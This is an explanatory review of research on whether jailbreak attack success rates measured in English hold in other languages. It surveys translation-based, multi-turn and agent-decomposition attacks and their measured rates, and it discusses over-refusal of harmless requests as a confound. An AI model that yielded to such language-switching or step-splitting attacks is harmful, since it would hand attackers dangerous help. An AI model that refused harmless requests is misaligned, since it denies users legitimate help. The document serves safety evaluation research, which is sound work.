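# Do attack success rates measured in one culture hold in other languages and legal systems?

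## What an attack success rate is and what transfer would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that helps someone commit fraud, build a weapon or harass a neighbour. Developers train the models to refuse such requests, but a person who gets a refusal can sometimes get the answer by asking in a different way. A prompt written for that purpose is called a jailbreak. Testing a model by sending it many jailbreaks is one form of red teaming, a practice AI researchers adopted from the military and computer security.

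The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial prompts that a judge scores as having drawn a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers routinely use these rates to claim that one model is more vulnerable than another, that a fix has made a model safer, or that one jailbreak works better than another. Most tests use English prompts and American or Western ideas of what is harmful. But people also use the same models in Korean, Hindi and Swahili, and under other countries' laws, so it matters whether a rate measured in English predicts how often attacks succeed in those settings.

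### How a jailbreak test produces a number

In a harmless, invented example, a library runs a chatbot and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels. A tester wants to know how well the ban works.

The tester starts with a harm category, which is a class of forbidden content or help. In a real test set this might be fraud or hate speech; here it is spoilers. The tester then writes base requests, which ask for the forbidden content without disguise. Here they are a hundred questions, each asking who the murderer is in a different novel. Next, the tester applies an attack method, a way of rephrasing or framing a base request so that the model is more likely to comply. In this example, each question comes from someone who claims to be proofreading the book. The chatbot answers all hundred prompts, and a judge, which can be a person or another model, applies a success criterion, the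 rule that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. If the rule is "the answer names the murderer" and 18 answers do, the attack success rate is 18%.

Real tests follow the same chain, including those built for particular countries, such as the ten-country set in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The 18% depends on the tester's choices as well as on the chatbot. Testers have to decide whether an answer counts as a success if it only hints at the murderer or confidently names the wrong character, and research groups decide this differently. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a judge model grade each answer from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal) and counted every grade below 4 as a success for the attacker. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, a study of English and Korean prompts about national security and public safety, Lee,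 Maurya and colleagues (2026) wrote up to seven yes/no questions for each prompt and weighted them by severity. Under that scheme, an answer that gives away one of six equally weighted details scores about 17%, while a yes/no rule would score the same answer as either 0% or 100%.

The number of tries also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure normally counts goals reached, not attacks that worked. The two counts agree if the tester sends one prompt per novel. But suppose the tester sends each prompt ten times and counts a novel as spoiled if any of the ten answers names the murderer. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So a model that behaves identically in English and Korean could have a one-try rate of 5% in English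 and a best-of-ten rate of 40% in Korean.

A chatbot can also get a low rate by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. One that refused every question about books would score 0%. Some test sets therefore also measure over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, such as a question about the year a novel came out. Lee and colleagues pair each adversarial prompt with a harmless one that uses similar keywords, and report the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) found that only 5 of 27 safety benchmarks measured over-refusal systematically. Over-refusal can distort comparisons between languages. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a test set in 12 languages, scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet as less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, but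 also found it highly oversensitive to harmless material in those two languages. At least part of its apparent safety there may have been general caution.

### Three ways to make a test set in another language

Suppose the library opens a branch in Seoul and the tester needs Korean prompts.

Translation puts a prompt into another language but keeps its original places, institutions and people. A Korean prompt, for example, might still ask about a murder in an English country house. This method takes the least work and gives every Korean prompt an English counterpart with the same scenario, so a difference in rates cannot come from a difference in scenario, though it can come from a bad translation. Ning and colleagues checked samples of their Bengali and Malay material and found errors in 71% and 36% of the plain machine translations, respectively. After models graded and repaired the text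 in a further round, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%. It is less clear how much such errors distort the results. Zhang and colleagues, using a different test set, found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier individual prompts became in another language, although a few severe mistranslations produced large outliers.

Even a flawless translation reflects the concerns of the people who wrote the original. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) give an example from medicine in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so health questions translated from English may leave out questions that Indian users have about symptoms and care.

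Transcreation adapts a prompt to another country by replacing its places, institutions and people with local counterparts, while keeping its intent. In the Korean version, the user asks who the murderer is in a Korean detective novel. Lee and colleagues had native speakers do this in four steps: find the references tied to the United States, translate the prompt into Korean, replace the American references with comparable Korean ones, and translate the result back into English to check that the intent was unchanged. Finding comparable references is the hard part. If the chatbot's training data covered the English novel well but barely included the Korean one, the chatbot may fail to name the murderer because it lacks the information, and the attack success rate will then drop for a reason unrelated to the ban.

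Mustafa and Wu make a different objection, that putting local names in a test set does not add harms its original list lacks. They describe a test set whose makers replaced the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, but kept the Western list of harms.

Native speakers can also write the prompts themselves, without an English original. This can change the harm categories. Korean testers, for example, might decide that novels hardly matter and that the real offence is giving away the last episode of a television drama. In one of the test sets that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items about everyday ethics, on subjects such as good manners during power cuts and the distinction between zakat (the alms that Islam requires) and voluntary charity. Translating an American test would not produce these items. But the work is slow and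 expensive. A hate speech collection in 15 African languages took more than 20 institutions. Native authorship does not guarantee a fair sample of a culture either, and about two-thirds of the contributors to one Arabic test set came from Egypt. Because the prompts have no English equivalents, a higher attack success rate in Bengali than in English might only mean that the Bengali prompts were harder to refuse.

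Most test sets mix these methods. Mustafa and Wu's review covers 37 benchmarks, ten of which measure general ability rather than safety. Twenty-five are hybrids, 8 were written entirely by native speakers, 2 are pure translations and 2 are wholly machine-generated. Much of the hybrid material is still translated English. In one of the largest collections, 77% of the 1.91 million samples are machine-translated from English.

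### Four things that might transfer

"Does the English result hold in Korea?" can be a question about the level of the attack success rate, or about the ranking of models, harm categories or attack methods. These four questions can have different answers, as the invented figures below show for the first two.

| Model | ASR in English | ASR in another language |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% |
| B | 15% | 40% |
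| C | 30% | 65% |

The ranking of models transfers perfectly here. A is the hardest to jailbreak in both languages and C the easiest, so a hospital choosing between the three could rely on the English test. But the level does not transfer. If a company releases a model only when its rate is below 10%, model A passes in English and fails badly in the other language. The company could not correct for this by multiplying the English rates by a constant, because A's rate rose fivefold and C's only a little more than twofold. The reverse can also happen. If A and C swapped their English rates in the other language and B's rate stayed the same, the average level would transfer exactly but the ranking would be reversed.

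Ning and colleagues gave nine models a vulnerability score in each language. The score averages results from a multiple-choice test of recognising harm with the rate of unsafe answers, so it is not a pure attack success rate. The three most vulnerable models in English were also the three most vulnerable in Chinese, in the same order. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, went from sixth safest in English to safest in Chinese, and GPT-4o fell from second safest to fifth. Whether this counts as transfer depends on which models one is choosing between.

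Rankings can mislead when they cover few models or the differences between models are small. Three models will keep the same order by chance one time in six. A rate of 20% measured on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so two models 3 points apart might change places on a second test in the same language.

The ranking of harm categories matters to a developer deciding where to add safety training. A developer whose model is weakest on fraud in English can tell whether to start with fraud in Indonesian too only if the category means the same thing in both tests, and often it does not. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers and found that the names and definitions of categories varied considerably. Some papers tested a single broad category, and one had 44.

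The ranking of attack methods matters to a team with time to try only a few attacks in a new language. If the proofreader's story is the best attack on the library's chatbot in English but a different framing works better in Korean, a team that tries only the story in Korean will report a success rate that is too low.

A change of language can itself be an attack method. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tests four attacks of this type in 18 languages, including plain translation, mixing languages within one prompt and writing a language in a different script. An English speaker who translates a request into Swahili to avoid a refusal is attacking the model, while a Swahili speaker who sends the same words is just asking. The measured rate is the same for both, but it measures evasion in the first case and everyday exposure in the second.

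### The English share of the research, and three positions

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and discarded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models. Their yearly counts add up to 169 English-only papers out of 218, or about 78%. In 2024, 118 papers were English-only and 35 covered any other language. Chinese came second to English and appeared about a tenth as often. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) did not name the language studied.

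The gap that Yong and colleagues describe widened in absolute numbers, but the English share barely changed between 2023 and 2024, at roughly three-quarters in both years. Their count is approximate because they found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety". They chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine learning conferences. If they were right, the English share across the whole field is higher than 78%.

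Krasnodębska and colleagues report that 78.5% of the datasets in an earlier catalogue of safety datasets were exclusively in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, are also English-only. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red teaming in more than one language. This may be changing. A set of voluntary commitments for model developers at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit included multilingual evaluation, though Bhatia and colleagues stress that it is not binding.

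With so little direct evidence from elsewhere, people who rely on English rates have to make one of three assumptions about other languages. The first is that English results largely carry over, because a model's readiness to refuse is mainly a single disposition that shows up across kinds of harm, as Zhang and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests. The second is that English results understate the risk elsewhere, because prompts that a model reliably refuses in English can succeed in other languages, especially low-resource languages (those with little digital text and few language-processing tools), as Ifebi and colleagues report. The third is that the rates may not be meaningfully comparable, because tests with different requests and different standards of harm may measure different things. This extends to cultures an argument that Chouldechova and colleagues make about models and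 attack methods.

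## The case that English results largely carry over

People who expect English results to carry over think a model learns refusal as one general disposition, rather than learning separately to refuse fraud in English, fraud in Thai and weapons in Korean. On their view, the model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and to refuse the harmful ones, and the language of a request makes little difference to either step. An English test then measures the general disposition, so a model that refuses well in English should also refuse well in Korean.

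### One factor behind many refusals

If refusal is a single disposition, models that refuse one kind of harmful request should tend to refuse others. Zhang and colleagues checked this on MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine other languages. They sent all 3,150 prompts to 61 model configurations (16 models, most at four randomness settings) and collected ten answers to each prompt. Then they ran a factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to check whether people who do well on one kind of test also do well on others.

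Suppose twenty chatbots each receive prompts about fraud, weapons and harassment. If the chatbots that refuse most often on fraud also refuse most often on the other two, a single number for each chatbot, its general readiness to refuse, describes the results fairly well. If some chatbots are strict about weapons and lax about fraud, and others are the reverse, describing the results takes at least two numbers per chatbot. Factor analysis estimates these numbers, called factors, and each factor has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the variation it accounts for. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by the second largest shows how far the leading factor dominates.

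On MultiJail the ratio was 7.37, well above the cut-off of 3 that Zhang and colleagues had set for treating safety as a single dimension. On XSafety, a second set of translated prompts, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline. Part of the drop may be noise, because they collected only one answer per prompt on XSafety. In their simulation of models with exactly one underlying factor, the leading component captured 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. But XSafety also covers different harms, including attempts to hijack a model's goals, and a model's resistance to these may depend on a different factor.

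Even a very high ratio would not show whether English results hold in other languages. Zhang and colleagues interpret the ratio as a finding about kinds of harm, and it is calculated from correlations, which don't depend on averages. If every model gave harmful answers 30 percentage points more often in Swahili than in English, the models would still rank in the same order and the ratio could be just as high.

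The ratio also doesn't show why refusals go together. A shared mechanism inside each model would produce the pattern, but so would a difference between companies, if some put more effort into safety across the board. The 61 configurations are also closer to 16 independent cases, from five developers, because two settings of the same model differed only about a tenth as much in estimated safety as two different models with similar failure rates. xAI's Grok configurations gave harmful answers up to 28.1% of the time, while no other developer's exceeded 11.8%, and an outlying family like this can produce a large first factor almost by itself.

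Configurations can also have different weak spots despite a strong general factor. Which harm categories were hardest to refuse was only moderately consistent across configurations (0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the differences were largest for subjects such as animal abuse, fraud and harassment. So a model's overall score is a poor guide to where it needs more training.

Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence about languages. They hid all the answers in one language, fitted a statistical model to the answers in the other nine, and predicted which of the hidden answers would be unsafe. They repeated this for each language. Given a random safe answer and a random unsafe one, the model rated the unsafe one as more likely to be unsafe about 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only each configuration's average safety in the other nine languages gives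 about 70%. Most of the improvement from 70% to 87.5% comes from knowing which requests are hard to refuse, so some requests seem to be hard to refuse whatever the language.

That result supports the carry-over view, but it has two gaps. The predictions drew on nine languages, whereas someone with only an English test has one. Predictions can also score well on the measure by putting answers in the right order, even if they are far off about the overall rate. Rankings of the configurations seem fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their safety scale around each of the nine other languages in turn, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, although 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English.

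### A shared direction inside the model

Correlations between test results cannot show that refusals in two languages have the same cause, so researchers have looked inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the points for many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and draw an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues found that in English, one such arrow, called the refusal direction, largely governs whether a model refuses.

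In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction differs between languages. They used Google Translate to put English prompts into 13 other languages, computed the direction for each language, and found that the directions were roughly parallel. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, it stopped complying with harmful prompts altogether in most of the languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai prompts had similar effects. These interventions are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the factor analysis is, because they show that changing a model's internals changes its behaviour.

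Yet without any intervention, the same models complied at very different rates in different languages. The table shows the share of 572 translated harmful prompts that each model complied with.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
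| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The ranking of the models carries over quite well here. Gemma complied least in 13 of the 14 languages, and in the other, Spanish, Llama complied with about one fewer prompt. Qwen complied most in 11 of the 14. The compliance rates do not carry over, since Llama's was 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues explain this by where prompts fall in the model's representation space. In English, harmful and harmless prompts form two well-separated clusters. In other languages the clusters are closer together, and the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse lie between them. The refusal direction is therefore the same in each language, but a harmful prompt in Korean may not lie far enough along it to trigger a refusal. They add that models seem to encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse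 it, and that the decision depends on the encoded harmfulness. The refusal step could then be common to all languages, while recognizing harm works much better in some than in others.

This explanation accounts for the difference between English and other languages better than for the differences among those other languages. On the researchers' measure of separation, Llama's clusters scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet Llama refused nearly everything in German and very little in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact cluster, which raises the score even when that cluster lies close to the harmless one.

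Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was also the only one of the 14 languages that is indisputably low-resource. Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates did not track the number of speakers. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian, and Yoruba has several times as many as either, but Belarusian has more text and language-processing tools than the other two.

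The English direction still had an effect in all three new languages. When Ivanova strengthened it, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Belarusian prompts worked in most of the other languages, but those computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no reliable effect anywhere, even in Bashkir and Tajik. At the layer where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, though a more similar Bashkir signal appeared in later layers.

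These figures may overstate attack success because Ivanova counts any answer that is not a refusal as compliance, even if it is irrelevant or garbled. In Belarusian, the 24.7% compliance rate corresponded to an attack success rate of only about 16%. The prompts were also machine-translated. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, reviewed them and is least confident about the Bashkir ones. Still, a great many answers would have to be garbled to account for a gap between 5% and 92%.

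Both studies therefore support a weaker claim than their results first suggest. English safety training seems to build a mechanism that other languages can also use. Harmful prompts usually trigger it in languages the model has learned well, but mostly do not in Tajik, at least in this model. Testing in English does not reveal that failure.

### How well plain translation works now

These four models are all small and open. Most people use commercial chatbots, where translating a harmful request and sending it once now rarely works. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tried this on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with MultiJail prompts in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. No other combination of model and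 language exceeded 10%.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83.49% rate that Deng and colleagues, who made MultiJail, measured for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023. They conclude that newer safeguards have made plain translation much less effective. But the two figures probably measure different attacks. The older one appears to come from runs in which Deng and colleagues paired each translated prompt with an instruction to misbehave. Their plain Kiswahili prompts seem to have drawn harmful answers only about 8% of the time. If so, plain translation into Kiswahili was already a weak attack in 2023, and the comparison doesn't show whether it has become weaker.

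The newer figure is also imprecise. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 prompts that survived machine translation best, so 17.4% is about eight harmful answers, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. They found no statistically significant effect of language on harmful answers, but with so few prompts they could easily have missed one. English had the lowest rate in every model, as one would expect if language had a modest effect.

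The larger MultiJail experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence that attack success rates are now low. Averaged over all ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the rate of harmful answers was 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude configurations, about 3% for DeepSeek's, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT's and 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini's. Only Grok's rates were much higher, and Grok gave harmful answers more often in English than in Swahili.

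A model with a low rate on single prompts can still be easy to jailbreak over several turns. Marx and Dunaiski also took 55 conversations in which people had got a model to give a harmful answer over several turns, translated them, and replayed them turn by turn. In English, the rates ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. In another round, native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The table gives average rates of harmful answers.

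| Language | Replayed automatically | Led by a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Safety varied by language in the replayed conversations, and the models were least safe in English. This contradicts the expectation that small languages are the weak point, but it is not clear evidence that the models were better protected in isiXhosa. Answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu were more often irrelevant or nonsensical, and the conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English, which made success in English more likely.

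Marx and Dunaiski attribute the improvement under native speakers to better translation. Translation can't explain all of it, because the English rate also rose, by 15 points, with no translation involved. The speakers could change course when a model resisted, whereas the scripts were replayed as written. The human sessions also covered only three of the seven models. Success rates depended heavily on the individual speaker too. In isiZulu, they ranged from 29% for one speaker to 79% for another, a wider gap than between any two languages in the table. With three speakers per language, and only one for Kiswahili, it is hard to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the speaker.

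### Agents attacked in seven languages

The most careful evidence that language matters little comes from tests of agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and pursues them over many turns. They tested it on agents running Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The goals came from AgentHarm, an English test set with 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. The attacker could try up to ten plans per prompt, of up to ten turns each.

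Talokar and colleagues counted successes and also estimated how likely each new plan was to be the first to succeed, compared with English attempts at the same goal. A ratio of 1 means the language made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means each new plan was twice as likely to be the first to succeed as in English.

Testing three models in six languages other than English gives 18 comparisons with English. In 13 of them, including all six for GPT-5.1, the 95% confidence interval contained 1, so there was no clear difference. Gemini was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, but the conversation records suggest that this was mostly because it often went along with the request but used its tools too imperfectly to achieve the harmful goal.

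Talokar and colleagues tested some objections to this conclusion. The three models scored between 70% and 79% on harmless tasks in every language, which suggests that agents don't seem equally safe in Telugu merely because weaker skills there offset weaker refusals. Human annotators checked samples in all seven languages and mostly agreed with the judges, which suggests the judges were reliable outside English. The conclusion also held when the attacker planned in the language of the attack instead of in English.

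Finding no clear difference does not show that there is none. For GPT-5.1 in Hindi, the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.95, so the data fit anything from no effect to almost a doubling. All six languages also have at least tens of millions of speakers, so the results don't test carry-over to smaller languages such as Bashkir, where the internal evidence for it was weakest.

In the study's tests of defences on Qwen, a short safety instruction at the start of the conversation cut harmful task completion by 33% to 41% in every language, with similar reductions in Telugu (37%) and English (39%). OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate model that screens messages, cut it by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu. These results bear on the single-disposition idea because they are what one would expect if the model's own readiness to refuse carries over between languages better than the filters around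 it do. A test of the bare model could therefore miss a difference between languages in the finished product, which often includes such filters.

Developers could settle much of this with their own data, since they can test every model they release in dozens of languages. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how the model handled harmful requests overall, in single prompts and in longer conversations, but doesn't break the results down by language. The card's table of contents lists multilingual performance under capability tests but not under safety tests. The summary also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, much as they did for Qwen, but not whether the improvement was the same in every language.

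### The same harms in other words

All the experiments in this section started from harmful requests written in English. MultiJail and XSafety are translations, and so are the prompts that Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Marx and Dunaiski used. The AgentHarm tasks were also first written in English. These experiments can show whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Thai, but not whether it would refuse a request that nobody would think of making in English, such as help with a fraud built on jeonse, the large deposits that Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent.

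People who hold the carry-over view can reply that a general disposition to refuse harm may cover Korean fraud too, but the shared direction gives a reason for doubt. A model refuses only requests it has classified as harmful, and classifying a country-specific harm may require information about local institutions that the model lacks in any language, including English. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation did not produce their main findings, because it explains little of the difference between languages and some models did worst on the original English. They concede that only prompts written by native speakers and matched across languages would fully settle the question, and that no existing test set has such prompts.

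## The case that English results understate the risk elsewhere

People who distrust English results point to harmful requests that a model refuses in English but answers in Zulu or Bengali. They argue that a developer who measures a 1% attack success rate in English should expect a much higher rate in languages with less text for a model to learn from. They can still accept that refusal is largely a single disposition across languages, and even that the safest model in English is usually the safest elsewhere.

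### The 2023 results

The claim goes back to two papers from October 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach wrote the first, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Human annotators then sorted the answers into three groups. The table shows the results for English, Bengali and the four low-resource languages.

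| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure is 79%, the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource languages drew a harmful answer. That rate applies to an attacker who can try all four. For a Zulu speaker who asks only in Zulu, the rate is 53%, still about 55 times the English rate.

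The combined figure would have been 53% if the attacks had succeeded on the same instructions in all four languages, and 84% if success in one language had been unrelated to success in the others. The actual figure is much closer to 84%, so a harmful answer in Zulu was a weak predictor of whether the same request would succeed in Hmong. This fits poorly with the later finding by Zhang and colleagues that some requests are hard to refuse in any language, though mistranslations may explain some of the variation between languages.

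The second paper, Deng and colleagues' *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), introduced MultiJail, the test set used in several of the experiments in the previous section. The paper reported that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to attack the model.

Researchers still cite both results as evidence of how models behave. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, quotes the 79% figure, and Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, quote that figure and the threefold difference. But the 79% comes from a single version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so it cannot show how a 2026 model behaves.

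### Why abilities might outrun safety training

Both papers trace the gap to the order in which developers train a model. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text in many languages, and picks up some Zulu even if Zulu is a tiny share of it. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. If abilities spread to more languages than refusals do, the model will be able to explain how to commit fraud in some languages in which it has not learned to refuse. Yong and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, a term they take from earlier work on jailbreaks.

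If this explanation is right, the risk should be highest in languages the model handles moderately well. In English, the model is competent but refuses harmful requests. Its grasp of Guarani is often too poor for its answers to be of any use to an attacker. Zulu is the dangerous case, because GPT-4 was competent enough in it to help but rarely refused. The explanation also implies that risk in a very small language could rise as models get better at it, unless their refusals improve at the same pace.

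Yong and colleagues say they showed that translation could get past GPT-4's safeguards but not why, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how the model had been trained on these languages. Some further support for the explanation comes from Deng and colleagues, who had a model generate its own safety examples in several languages and report that training on them reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues' experiments on the refusal direction also suggest a more exact version of the explanation, in which refusal itself carries over to other languages but the model detects harm less reliably in languages it handles less well.

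### Requests that a model handles safely in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, measures how often prompts that a model answered safely in English draw unsafe answers in another language. The paper excludes prompts that also drew harmful answers in English, because translation didn't cause those failures. Across ten widely used models and 78 low-resource languages, the mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

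The library chatbot from the first section, which must not reveal the endings of novels, illustrates this measure. Suppose two versions of it, A and B, each get a hundred questions in English and then the same hundred in Swahili.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Endings revealed in English | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Endings revealed in Swahili | 26 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Increase in attack success rate | 16 points | 10 points |
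| Revealed in Swahili after a refusal in English | 18 of 90 | 20 of 50 |
| Conditional bypass rate | 20% | 40% |

The switch to Swahili is worse for A by the ordinary rates, but twice as bad for B as for A by the conditional rate. The conditional rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how far to trust a pass on an English test.

The bypass rate can also be high when language makes no difference. A chatbot that reveals an ending 30% of the time, at random, in any language would refuse about 70 of the hundred English questions. If a tester asked those 70 again in Swahili, it would reveal about 21 endings, a bypass rate of 30%. Repeating them in English would give about the same rate. Real models are less random, but a bypass rate is evidence about language only to the extent that it exceeds the rate from repeating the refused questions in English.

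Migone reports that some language families have much higher bypass rates than others, in a pattern that most of the ten models share. The ten results are not independent evidence that those languages are less safe, because all the models received the same machine translations. Machine translation into a poorly supported language can produce broken or repetitive text, and models tend to react to such text in similar ways, whatever their safety training. Migone therefore says that the shared ordering is confounded with degenerate translations. The differences between models in how they order the languages are more reliable evidence, since bad translations alone can't easily explain why models respond differently to identical text. Those differences survived every control that Migone applied.

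The ranking of the models is much less reliable. Migone used the same answers to compute the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes that estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme.

A second invented case shows how this can happen. In English, chatbot C refuses 60 easy questions and gives in on 40 hard ones, while chatbot D refuses all 100. In Swahili, C reveals 12 of the 60 endings it had protected, or 20%. D reveals 6 of the same 60 and 20 of the 40 hard ones, or 26% overall. C looks safer if a tester scores each chatbot on the questions it refused in English, but D looks safer, at 10% against 20%, if the tester counts only the 60 questions that both refused. The first method penalises D for having refused the hard questions in English. A buyer should therefore not rely on a ranking by bypass rate unless it stays the same under several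 ways of choosing which questions to count.

Migone also has a commercial connection to the subject. Welo Data (2026) lists Fernando Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation, and the company sells multilingual data for training AI. Welo Data (2025) had already announced a study with the same numbers of models and languages, probably based on the same data. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes that study in more detail and ends with an invitation to readers to have their models evaluated.

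The company makes a bolder claim than Migone's paper. It presents language family as a strong predictor of unsafe answers, with odds 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. (If the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rate in those families would be 41% to 45%.) The company suggests that the cause is the amount of training data in each family, and doesn't mention the translation problem. Migone's paper, published ten months later, weakens this claim, which is some reassurance that the commercial interest did not decide the paper's conclusions.

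The account also helps explain why these rates are so much higher than those Zhang and colleagues measured on MultiJail. Welo Data's prompts covered 14 harm categories, including medical advice and misinformation, and some were controversial rather than clearly harmful. An automated grader determined which answers counted as unsafe. For one group of models, the share of unsafe answers was high in English too and rose by less than 6 points in other languages. Such models can have high bypass rates for the same reason the random chatbot does.

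### What 75 prompts can show

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a much smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B. The study took 75 English prompts from HarmBench, machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and used a small safety model to judge the answers. None of the English prompts produced an unsafe answer, while the translated versions produced 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%).

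Although all 75 English answers were safe, the true English rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to about 4%. At a rate of 4%, a run of 75 safe answers would still happen about one time in twenty (0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.047). The data therefore do not support any claim about how many times riskier the other languages are.

The results support a difference in rates. Gaikwad reports that if the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 770 tests. That calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests failed in Swahili but not in English, and none failed only in English. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of all eight failing only in Swahili would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe answers of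 the non-English languages, the equivalent chance is 1 in 32. The evidence is therefore weaker than the pooled figure suggests, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

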